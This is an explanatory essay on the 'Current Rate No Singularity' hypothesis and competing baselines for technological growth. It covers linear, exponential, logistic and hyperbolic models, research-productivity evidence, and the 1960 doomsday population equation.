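# The Current Rate No Singularity hypothesis and other baselines for singularity forecasts

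## Growth curves, singularities and baselines

The Current Rate No Singularity (CRNS) hypothesis is the assumption that technology will keep advancing at its current rate, without a singularity. A technological singularity is, roughly, a change in which progress becomes far faster than any past trend implies, usually because machines take over the work of research. The label CRNS comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and few other people use it. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers use other terms to debate the same question of what to expect of technology by default, before hearing any special argument. Some expect it to grow by a steady percentage each year. Others expect the growth rate to keep rising, the curve to flatten out, or growth to pass through separate eras, each with its own rate.

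Any of these answers can serve as a baseline, a default prediction that a more dramatic forecast has to beat. Comparing them takes a little mathematics, most of which fits in one equation, and some care with the word "singularity", which has so many meanings that it can confuse readers.

### What people mean by "singularity"

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Three are about speed: accelerating change (technology grows exponentially or faster), self-improving technology (better tools make it quicker to build better tools) and infinite progress (the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time). Two are about minds: an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems build still smarter ones, and simply the arrival of superintelligence. Another is a "prediction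 horizon", a point past which nobody can foresee much. The remaining three are turning points: a phase transition to a new form of organization, a complexity disaster in which growing interconnection ends in crisis, and an inflection point, where growth that had been speeding up begins to slow. Sandberg thought that accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion were the main groupings, and that few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible.

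Some of these meanings conflict. If accelerating change includes ordinary exponential growth, then the singularity is the current rate continuing, and "current rate, no singularity" is a contradiction. If the singularity is an inflection point, it marks the start of a slowdown.

In a 2018 blog post, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten distinguished the literal meaning of the word from the loose one. Mathematicians use it when the growth rate of a quantity goes to infinity. For machine intelligence to do that, its doubling time would have to shrink to zero. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect this, and concluded that the Singularity must be something else, such as very fast but finite change. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones make a similar distinction between a "Type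 I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every moment, and a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by some date. They read the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea, as predicting Type II, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose date is 2045, as predicting Type I. Two people who each name a year for "the singularity" may therefore be forecasting different things.

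Current usage is looser still. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Dario Amodei of the rival company Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Amodei's cofounder Jack Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun, meaning that AI now speeds up science and technology so much that humans will struggle to keep up (speech in Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*). An industry analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed disagreed with Altman, but largely because the analyst's definition requires AI systems to set their own goals and sustain themselves, so growth statistics could not settle the disagreement.

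For comparing forecasts with a baseline, the loose sense of "singularity" works best if it is measured against past trends and defined as progress far faster than any of them implies. The literal sense is the date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value, and it needs a separate name, "finite-time singularity".

### One equation for four curves

Let y be some quantity that measures technology or output. A single equation covers most of the baselines:

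dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount y gains per unit of time. The constant s scales this growth, and B is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B, so B determines how that rate changes as y grows.

If B is −1, the right side of the original equation is s, so y gains the same amount every year and growth is linear. If B is 0, y^B equals 1 however large y becomes, so the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time (about 23 years at 3% a year). If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as y rises, and growth is hyperbolic.

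Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces the equation to a 1960 paper on world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. They wanted something more general than an exponential because exponential growth requires no interaction between the parts of a population. For example, two villages that each grow at 2% a year without any contact also grow at 2% when counted together. Real people copy each other's inventions and compete for each other's land, and how much they do so depends on how many people there are. B is positive if, on balance, a larger population raises the growth rate, and negative if it lowers it.

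The S-curve, or logistic curve, needs one more term, for a ceiling K:

dy/dt = s·y·(1 − y/K)

While y is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is very nearly exponential. As y approaches K, the bracket falls towards zero and growth stops. The yearly gain is largest at the inflection point, where y is half of K. In Sandberg's example, y is knowledge and K is everything anyone could ever know.

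Exponential growth makes a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis spaces 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). Hyperbolic growth bends upward from that line, and logistic growth bends below it.

### When the formula reaches infinity

With B above 0 the curve does something stranger than grow quickly. Smith and Moore, in a teaching page for the Mathematical Association of America, lead students through the steps. Put everything involving y on one side, which gives y^−(1+B) dy = s dt. Integrate both sides from the starting value y₀, and rearrange:

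y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks as time passes. When it reaches zero, y is infinite, and that happens at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Today's growth rate, g, is s·y₀^B, so the expression reduces to something anyone can work out on paper:

time to infinity = 1/(B·g)

If the current growth rate is 3% a year, the singularity is 1/0.03, or about 33, years away when B = 1. It is about 61 years away when B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output over the past 12,000 years.

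A curve can double infinitely many times before a fixed date if its doubling times shrink fast enough. With B = 1 and growth of 3% today, the first doubling takes 16.7 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total is 33.3 years. With B = 0.55 and the same initial growth rate, the first doubling takes 19 years and each later one takes about 68% as long as the one before, for a total of 61 years.

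No real quantity becomes infinite, and the people who use these formulas generally know it. Sandberg points out that Newton's and Einstein's equations for gravity also contain singularities. These mark where the theory stops applying, and physicists use the equations anyway. Ord (2026) similarly allows, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that a hyperbolic model of AI could fit well over a huge range of capability before some limit takes over. It therefore seems best to treat 1/(B·g) as an upper limit on how long growth can follow the formula.

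Rising growth rates do not have to lead to infinity in finite time, though. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next. If that pattern continued, the quantity would outgrow every exponential but remain finite at every date. The same is true if y increases by y·log(y) per unit of time, a rule that falls between B = 0 and any positive B. Evidence of acceleration therefore counts against a constant growth rate, but it does not establish that growth is hyperbolic.

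### Why ten years of data settle so little

Suppose a quantity is growing at 3% a year today, compounded continuously. The table gives its size at later dates, as a multiple of today's size, under five assumptions.

| Assumption | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (B = −1) | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 10 times today's level | 1.34 | 1.78 | 2.32 | 3.70 |
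| Exponential (B = 0) | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 4.48 |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 1.39 | 2.07 | 3.46 | 23.8 |
| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 10.0 | infinite at year 33 |

The assumptions give very different results by year 50, but the differences are small after ten years, when the quantity has grown 35% on the exponential, 39% with B = 0.55 and 43% with B = 1. The gap between the first two is about one year's growth. A small error in the growth rate could hide it, since an exponential at 3.3% a year instead of 3% also reaches 39%, and few measures of technology are accurate to a third of a percentage point. An analyst could then distinguish the two curves only by the change in growth rate within the decade, which with B = 0.55 rises from 3% a year to 3.6%. The logistic is even harder to distinguish from the exponential, since the two are within one percentage point of each other after ten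 years.

Measurements of AI progress show how hard it is to tell an exponential from the early part of an S-curve. The research group METR tracks the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that an exponential closely fitted the results for 12 leading models, but warned that the early part of an S-curve would look much the same. Less than a year later, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models and found that its inflection point had already passed, in June 2025. Their curve fitted the data more closely than METR's did, but it had an extra parameter, and they scored it on the same points they had used to fit it. This is fairly weak evidence for a plateau, and Ge and colleagues wrote that data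 alone could not rule out either curve.

More data would help describe the curve so far, but a finite record can't confirm or rule out a singularity, at least without assuming a particular equation. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on how the growth rate responds to the level of the growing quantity, at every level it might reach. Growth that is slow now could therefore speed up enough later to produce a singularity, and growth that is fast now could slow down and never produce one.

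### What a null model is for

Scientists often handle this sort of uncertainty with a null model, a deliberately simple description of what the data would look like if the effect in question were absent. In a drug trial, the null model is that the drug does nothing. If the patients' results would be very unlikely under that assumption, the researchers reject it. Otherwise they fail to reject it, which doesn't show that the drug does nothing, because the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

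Suppose, for example, that growth follows the hyperbola with B = 0.55, starting from 3% a year, and that booms and slumps scatter each year's growth around the curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An analyst takes constant growth as the null and tests whether the growth rate is trending upward, accepting the usual 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten years of data, the analyst will detect the acceleration only about one time in ten, so the test will usually fail to reject constant growth even though it is false. With thirty years of data, the analyst will detect the acceleration about nine times in ten, but by then half the time until the formula reaches infinity will have passed.

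The choice of null hypothesis therefore matters a good deal. *Not Null Enough* (Bausman and Halina, 2018) found that ecologists and animal psychologists tend to label the simpler hypothesis "null" and accept it until somebody disproves it. Bausman and Halina argue that this is unjustified, because the null's special treatment in a proper statistical test comes from the experiment and the mathematics, not from simplicity alone. They call hypotheses that lack this basis "pseudo-null hypotheses". Constant technological growth may be one, since no randomized experiment has tested it.

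Bausman (2018), in *Modeling*, distinguishes null modeling, which tests whether some process is causing a pattern at all, from baseline modeling, which measures how much various processes matter by looking at departures from a reference. Baseline modeling is the more modest use of a simple model, because the baseline does not have to be true. A forecaster can learn something from how far computing or world output has strayed from a path of constant 3% growth without believing that anything ever grows at that constant rate.

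Choosing a baseline still requires a judgment about what kind of growth to expect by default. In a second post, after setting aside the literal singularity, Felten took exponential growth as the obvious hypothesis and put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, partly on the grounds that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments under the first post. Christiano agreed that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but argued that nearly every measure of human output has accelerated over longer periods, with population growth rising from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano accepted that growth cannot speed up forever, but saw the open question as whether there is room left for it to reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity.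 Felten and Christiano disagree here more about the default than about any forecast, largely because they look back over different lengths of time.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the unit of measurement. Felten's main illustration of diminishing returns was computer chess, where Elo ratings rose almost linearly for over thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. Felten called Elo the natural measure of skill, but Ord notes that it is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Over those thirty years, chess programs therefore made linear progress in rating points and exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A forecaster who assumes that chess programs will keep improving "at the current rate" has to specify which of these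 measures the rate refers to.

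## The Current Rate No Singularity hypothesis and the case for a constant growth rate

CRNS began as a way of stating dates. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, laid out a strategy for building an AI that could improve itself, and for doing so before other inventions wrecked the world. An appendix explains "CRNS time". The CRNS date of a technology is the year in which it would arrive if progress went on at its present pace and nobody stepped in to hurry it along. In January 2000, something at "2020 CRNS" was therefore about 20 years of ordinary progress away. The appendix gives these dates:

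| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) | 2010–2012 |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| First contributions from people with brains modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

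Yudkowsky called these best guesses and left most of the reasoning for another occasion. He explained his estimate for nanotechnology in the most detail. A 1995 magazine article had quoted the engineer Eric Drexler as predicting it for 2015. Yudkowsky adjusted for later developments and gave a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015 and a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and large investments.

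The forecasts were meant to identify deadlines. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that could kill everyone, and wanted a smarter-than-human AI to exist first so that it could prevent the catastrophe. Nanotechnology was projected for 2010 and AI for 2020, so AI had to arrive at least ten years sooner, and the plan therefore aimed for 2005 to 2010. Yudkowsky ruled out uploading because it would have had to arrive 30 years sooner and was harder to accelerate with money.

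Yudkowsky clearly did not believe that technology would continue at its current rate with no singularity. The plan defines the Singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and describes ordinary life as unstable, bound to end in either self-destruction or better minds. Yudkowsky used "no singularity" only as a condition for estimating how far away a development was, much as a driver might say that a town is two hours away "without traffic" while expecting traffic. The condition works even for the AI date, since it covers only the years before that date. The CRNS hypothesis treats the same condition as the expected outcome, which is a much stronger claim.

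### A short and thin record

Each CRNS date also assumes that none of the other technologies has arrived yet. This confused the dates' first readers, who were members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. The earliest known use of the term there is in Yudkowsky's *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future* (1999), which in June put uploading at 2040 and spelled out CRNS as "Current-Rate No-Singularity time". In July, Yudkowsky's *Re: IA vs. AI* (1999) used CRNS dates to argue against waiting until all of humanity could upload together. It put nanotechnology at 2015 and mass uploading at 2060, so somebody would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years. List member den Otter (1999) replied in *Re: IA vs. AI* that 25 years would be enough, because only the first wave of uploads mattered.

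Other members doubted that the dates could be subtracted from each other. John Clark (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, thought uploading would follow soon after nanotechnology, whenever that came. Den Otter made the same point more sarcastically, saying that if mass uploading took 45 years from the first working nanomachine, progress would be slowing down. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, replied that the dates left nanotechnology out on purpose, and introduced a second timeline, "NRNS", which starts when nanotechnology arrives. (Yudkowsky did not spell out the letters, but the N presumably stands for nanotechnology.) On this timeline, uploading takes four years and a supermarket version about six. If nanotechnology had come in 2015, uploading would have been due in 2019 instead of 2040, and mass uploading in 2021 instead of 2060.

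A list of CRNS dates can be badly wrong about the order and spacing of events even if each date is reasonable on its own, because one invention changes how quickly the next is developed. Any forecast that extrapolates technologies one at a time has this weakness.

The dates were also less well supported than they seemed. Yudkowsky had credited the 2040 figure for uploading to a paper by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Den Otter checked the paper and could not find the figure there. Yudkowsky agreed, noted that Merkle was writing about mapping the brain's wiring rather than uploading, and supposed that the number must have come from somewhere else. The 2040 figure still went into the plan five months later.

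The term CRNS did not catch on. In *Re: AI Researchers*, Robert Bradbury (1999) complained of never being able to remember what it stood for, and a month later another member asked what it meant. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: Singularity?* (1999), expanded the letters and added that AI researchers would need until 2020 "if I'm not running things". Nearly all the known uses are in Yudkowsky's messages and in the plan, much of which Yudkowsky marked as obsolete after founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000. None has turned up in the archive of SL4, a later mailing list on similar subjects. Searches could easily miss other uses, since the site that hosted the Extropians archive kept search engines from indexing it, according to a comment on LessWrong. Still, there seems to be no dataset, model or published test under the name CRNS. Testing the hypothesis against work done under other names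 first requires deciding what the "current rate" measures.

### Three readings of "current rate"

Yudkowsky did not say which rate CRNS holds constant. Some of the CRNS dates came from experts' guesses about calendar years, which would already include whatever acceleration the experts expected. A more exact forecast could hold any of three things fixed: the amount of progress made each year, the percentage by which technology improves each year, or the pace at which that percentage rises.

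Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the best-known illustration of how much this matters. He argued that most people assume, without noticing, that the amount of progress per year stays fixed, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line and because they remember the recent past best. On that assumption, the 21st century will bring 100 years of progress at the 2001 rate, but Kurzweil expected about 20,000.

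Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each whole decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the first counts as 2 × 10 years of progress, the next as 4 × 10, and the last as 1,024 × 10, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800. The same rounding up affects another of Kurzweil's figures. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil answered that a hundred years of progress at today's rate would take only 25 calendar years, but with smooth doubling it would take 30.

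A rate of progress that doubles every decade is ordinary exponential growth at about 7% a year, because when a quantity grows by a constant percentage, its yearly gains grow by the same percentage. The percentage matters a great deal. The table shows how many years' worth of progress at today's rate a century would bring under each reading, for technologies improving at 2% and 7% a year.

| What stays constant | Starting at 2% a year | Starting at 7% a year |
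|---|---|---|
| The yearly gain | 100 | 100 |
| The percentage growth rate | 320 | 14,800 |
| The pace at which the growth rate rises (here by 1% of itself each year) | 1,500 | 2.1 million |

At 2% a year, roughly the rate at which American incomes grow, a century of exponential growth produces 320 years of progress, which is much more than 100 but far less than 20,000. Kurzweil's contrast therefore depends less on exponential growth itself than on the claim that progress doubles every decade.

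The evidence for that claim is mixed. Kurzweil inferred it partly from "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes in method, which he describes in the essay as arriving at ever shorter intervals: tens of thousands of years for fire and the wheel, a century or two by the year 1000, and a few years by 2001. But this pattern depends on which inventions are counted, and it is easy to list more from recent decades than from the Stone Age. The figures for computing are better evidence because they measure a defined quantity, though computing may not represent other technologies. Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 machines from across the 20th century and found that the doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one.

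Kurzweil's explanation, the law of accelerating returns, has three parts. Better tools help people make the next tools, which gives exponential growth. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more money and people, so the growth rate itself rises. When a method reaches its limits, a new one replaces it. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. The law thus predicts faster-than-exponential growth, which is the bottom row of the table.

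Kurzweil's singularity therefore needs no break in the trend, because it is the part of the existing curve that is too steep for people to follow. So "current rate, no singularity" works as a baseline only if it is clear whether the "current rate" is the yearly gain or the percentage growth. For instance, if the CRNS date of AI meant 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, the date would be 2020 with constant yearly gains and about 2012 if the pace doubled every decade.

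### Two percent a year for 150 years

Constant absolute gains each year are easy to reject, at least for the economy. In a paper for the Jackson Hole Symposium, the economist Charles Jones (2023) described American growth as surprisingly stable at 2% a year for the past 150 years. At that rate, income per person rises almost 20-fold over 150 years. If Americans had instead gained the same number of dollars every year as in the first, income would have risen only fourfold, and the growth rate would have fallen from 2% to 0.5%.

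This stability is the best argument for a constant growth rate. Electric power, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all came into use during those 150 years. Each changed how people lived, and a well-informed observer could have argued each time that growth was about to take off, but it never did for long. An economy may need a steady supply of inventions on that scale just to keep growing at 2%, in which case another one is no reason to expect a higher rate.

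Growth theory offers a possible explanation. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) sets out the "semi-endogenous" model, which starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A better tractor design, for example, can help every farmer, while an additional tractor helps only one. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. Since people produce the ideas, more researchers means a higher income for everyone.

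In symbols, let A be the stock of ideas, measured by what it adds to income per person, and let R be the amount of research effort. New ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = β·R·A^φ

where β is a constant and φ says how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, old ideas help researchers find new ones. If it is negative, researchers have already picked the easy ideas and the rest are harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = β·R·A^(φ−1). When φ is less than 1, a growing A drags the growth rate down and a growing R pushes it up. The growth rate stays constant only if the two cancel, which requires

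g = (growth rate of R) / (1 − φ)

Steady growth in this model thus results from two opposed trends. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) reports that U.S. research effort grew by 4.2% a year and that ideas raised income by 1.61% a year. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.38, so 1 − φ, the inverse of that ratio, is about 2.6 and φ is about −1.6. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping growth at the same percentage therefore takes about six times as much research (2 to the power 2.6).

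### Are ideas getting harder to find?

That figure comes from two economy-wide growth rates, and its accuracy depends on the model. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same thing more directly, in particular industries, products and firms. They treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher brings about. They then calculated research productivity by dividing measured growth by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers rather than a headcount.

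The most famous case studied by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This amounts to growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously, and the rate appeared constant for decades. Yet maintaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate had stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or roughly 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose and productivity fell in every case they examined. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund applied the method outside the United States and found a similar result.

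Chip research has become harder fairly slowly relative to how much chips have improved. Research effort rose 18-fold over some 20 doublings of transistor density, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. In the American economy as a whole, the increase was sixfold per doubling. Chip research got harder at 7% a year mainly because chips improved so fast. The two per-doubling figures are not strictly comparable, since a doubling of transistor density is a much smaller advance than a doubling of what ideas contribute to income.

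The claim that ideas are getting harder to find also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Twenty doublings multiply the density of a chip by about a million, so the latest doubling added roughly a million times as many transistors per chip as an early one. Even divided among 18 times as many researchers, that is more than 50,000 times as many added transistors per researcher. Someone who measured progress by the number of transistors added per chip each year could conclude from the same history that researchers had become vastly more productive. Bloom and colleagues have a good reason to prefer percentages, since economists are trying to explain steady percentage growth, but the choice matters for anyone who quotes their result as proof that science is slowing down. Progress in chips did not slow down over their period, though it took more researchers to sustain.

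*Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay for readers outside economics, argues that growth in general can continue even as research productivity falls. If research productivity halves while the number of researchers doubles, growth stays the same. To predict stagnation, one also has to show that the number of researchers will stop rising fast enough to offset the fall in productivity.

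### A rate that depends on more researchers

The obvious objection is that a constant growth rate depends on ever more researchers, and nothing in Jones's model guarantees that research effort will grow at 4.2% a year. If it grows more slowly, the economy eventually will too, and the 2% growth of the past 150 years will turn out to have depended on conditions that did not last.

Jones accepts most of this. Jones writes that in the long run the number of researchers must grow at the same rate as the population, because the share of people who do research can't rise forever. If a country with a constant workforce employed 2% of it in research and increased research effort by 4.2% a year through hiring alone, everyone in the workforce would be a researcher after 93 years.

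According to a set of slides on Jones's paper, population growth accounts for only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from changes that can't continue indefinitely: more years of schooling, better use of people's talents and a rising share of resources going to research around the world. Jones concludes that growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years and could slow markedly. With a ratio of 0.38, a population growing 1% a year would support only 0.4% annual growth from ideas, and a constant population would eventually support none.

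In the extreme case where research effort stops growing tomorrow and stays at its present level, the income growth from new ideas would slow from 1.6% this year to 0.8% in the 24th year and 0.5% in the 50th. Ideas would follow the general growth equation with a feedback exponent B of φ − 1, or −2.6. This is below the −1 of linear growth, so even the absolute yearly gain would shrink. New ideas would raise income by 14% over ten years, compared with 17% at the current rate, and by 54% over fifty years, compared with 124%.

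Based on these numbers, a constant growth rate seems a decent guess for a decade, even if the forces behind it fail at once. They would probably fail slowly. Using the same rate for a century also means assuming that research effort will keep growing at about 4% a year, reaching 67 times its current level. Falling population growth makes this harder to believe.

The same dependence allows growth to speed up. Jones asks how many potential Einsteins the world has missed because China and India were poor for so long and because barriers kept women from becoming inventors. Educating and employing such people could keep research effort growing for decades, which would delay the slowdown but hardly produce a singularity. For ideas to add 10% a year to income in the long run, research effort would have to grow by about 26% a year, doubling every 2.7 years. No human population can grow that fast,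 although AI systems that work as researchers perhaps could.

Jones's model therefore supports the CRNS hypothesis only if the growth of research effort can be taken as given. The model explains how growth can stay at a constant percentage for a very long time even though each new idea takes more research than the last, and it makes the current rate depend on the growth of research effort, which can be measured. For most of history, however, better technology produced more food, which supported more people who could think of the next improvement. If research effort rises because technology does, the balance that keeps growth constant need not hold.

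## The case for hyperbolic growth as the baseline

Growth looks steady over the past 150 years, but over the past 12,000 it has sped up enormously. Roodman points out that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. If growth keeps accelerating as it has since the invention of farming, a singularity follows. Using the longer record as the guide therefore shifts the burden of proof to people who forecast no singularity, who have to explain why the acceleration will stop.

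Hyperbolic growth has a plausible mechanism, and some hyperbolic curves fit the past surprisingly well. The most famous of these curves put the singularity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

### How growth can feed on itself

Imagine a farming world in which nearly everyone lives close to subsistence. Suppose each person has the same small chance of hitting on a useful idea, and each idea raises the productivity of the land by the same small percentage. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, so the growth rate of technology, T, is proportional to the population, N:

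(dT/dt)/T = c·N

The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. When better technology produces more food, more children survive, and the population grows until everyone is back at subsistence. In the simplest case the land supports a population proportional to technology, N = b·T. If N and T keep the same ratio, they must grow at the same percentage rate, so

(dN/dt)/N = c·N

This is the general growth equation with B = 1: whenever the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too.

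A slightly more realistic version lets the population take time to catch up with the food supply. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, describes one by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

dN/dt = a·(b·T − N)·N
dT/dt = c·N·T

The first equation describes an S-curve whose ceiling, b·T, rises with technology. In the second, people raise that ceiling by improving technology. Together they produce a nearly hyperbolic curve, which accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BCE and 1962. Many curves that stay low for two thousand years and then rise steeply would also fit the data well, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

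The loop can continue even if ideas get harder to find. In the modern American economy, keeping the growth rate constant takes about six times as much research each time the stock of ideas doubles. If doubling the number of people on the same land cuts income per person by about a fifth, a doubling of technology can feed eight times as many people before income falls back to subsistence. If the share of people with new ideas stays the same, research effort also rises eightfold, which is more than the sixfold required, so growth speeds up.

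In general, B = 1 − α(1 − φ), where φ is the effect of past discoveries on new ones in Jones's model and α is the percentage by which income per person falls when the population rises by 1%. In the example, α is one third and B is only about 0.13. If crowding reduced income more, so that doubling the population cut it by 30%, better technology would feed only four times as many people and growth would slow down, so the mechanism allows hyperbolic growth but doesn't guarantee it.

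### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday* (1960) applied this kind of equation to the world's population. Biologists usually expected populations to follow an S-curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle, because more animals means more competition for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ because they can communicate. A larger human population can form what they called a coalition against nature, and may therefore grow faster.

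They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding any that seemed merely to repeat another, and fitted a curve by least squares:

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

"Years left" means the time remaining until the fitted date of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. In the notation of the growth equation, B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The population always takes roughly half of the remaining time to double. (The paper prints a factor of 0.445, but its formula gives 0.503.) Shendruk (2026) writes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960 and, on this formula, would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

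The decimal date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the choice of day was a joke (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his two coauthors settled on the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

The stability of the predicted date is a better argument for the population formula in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" than the formula's fit. The paper calculates that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict when population would become infinite to within 300 years of that date, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The predicted date stayed roughly the same for a thousand years, whereas under steady exponential growth it would have kept moving later.

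The table compares the formula with population estimates, in billions. The estimates up to 1950 come from DeLong (1998), which follows the economist Michael Kremer, and the later ones are rounded United Nations figures.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1750 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
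| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 41.6 | 8.0 |

The formula differs by about 7% on average from the 24 estimates it was fitted to. It fits later estimates for the first millennium much less closely, so its famous fit was partly due to the estimates available in 1960.

The hyperbolic forecast did well for three decades. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms wrote that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections only began to falter around 1993.

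The growth rate fell below the formula's much earlier. Between 1960 and 1975 the population grew by about 2.0% a year, faster than the formula's 1.7%. Between 1975 and 1990 it grew by 1.8% a year, while the formula required 2.3%. The population was still above the formula's prediction in 1987 only because of the lead it had built up by the mid-1970s. Anyone who checked the size of the population instead of its growth rate would have noticed the formula's failure more than ten years late.

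The prediction's margin of 5.5 years extends to 2032, but growth is now 1% a year or less. Because the exponent B is close to 1, the time to infinity is about one divided by the growth rate. The formula therefore now puts doomsday at least a century away, and the date is moving further off as growth slows. The data never fixed the date very precisely. mokslasplius.lt's *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a singularity around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99 also fits reasonably well.

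Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect the population to become infinite. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads their paper as tongue-in-cheek, with limits on growth as its real subject. On that reading, the date was a warning about what would happen if nothing changed, rather like Yudkowsky's CRNS dates.

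### A test with isolated societies

The growth rate and population could both rise over time without one causing the other. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, looked for evidence that could distinguish a causal link from a shared upward trend.

Part of the paper repeats von Foerster's exercise over a much longer period, using population figures that go back a million years. Kremer related the population at each date to its growth rate until the next date. This is a harder test than fitting one curve through all the points, because the equation has to account for each step separately. According to Roodman, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, using data up to 1960. That is close to simple proportionality between growth rate and population and, if anything, slightly more explosive.

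The more original test compared societies that had no contact with each other. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, and Australia from Tasmania. People in all these places had similar technology at the time, so the larger regions began with more people. If people are the source of ideas, the most populous region should have advanced the most over the same centuries, whereas if technology simply improves with time, the regions should have stayed about level.

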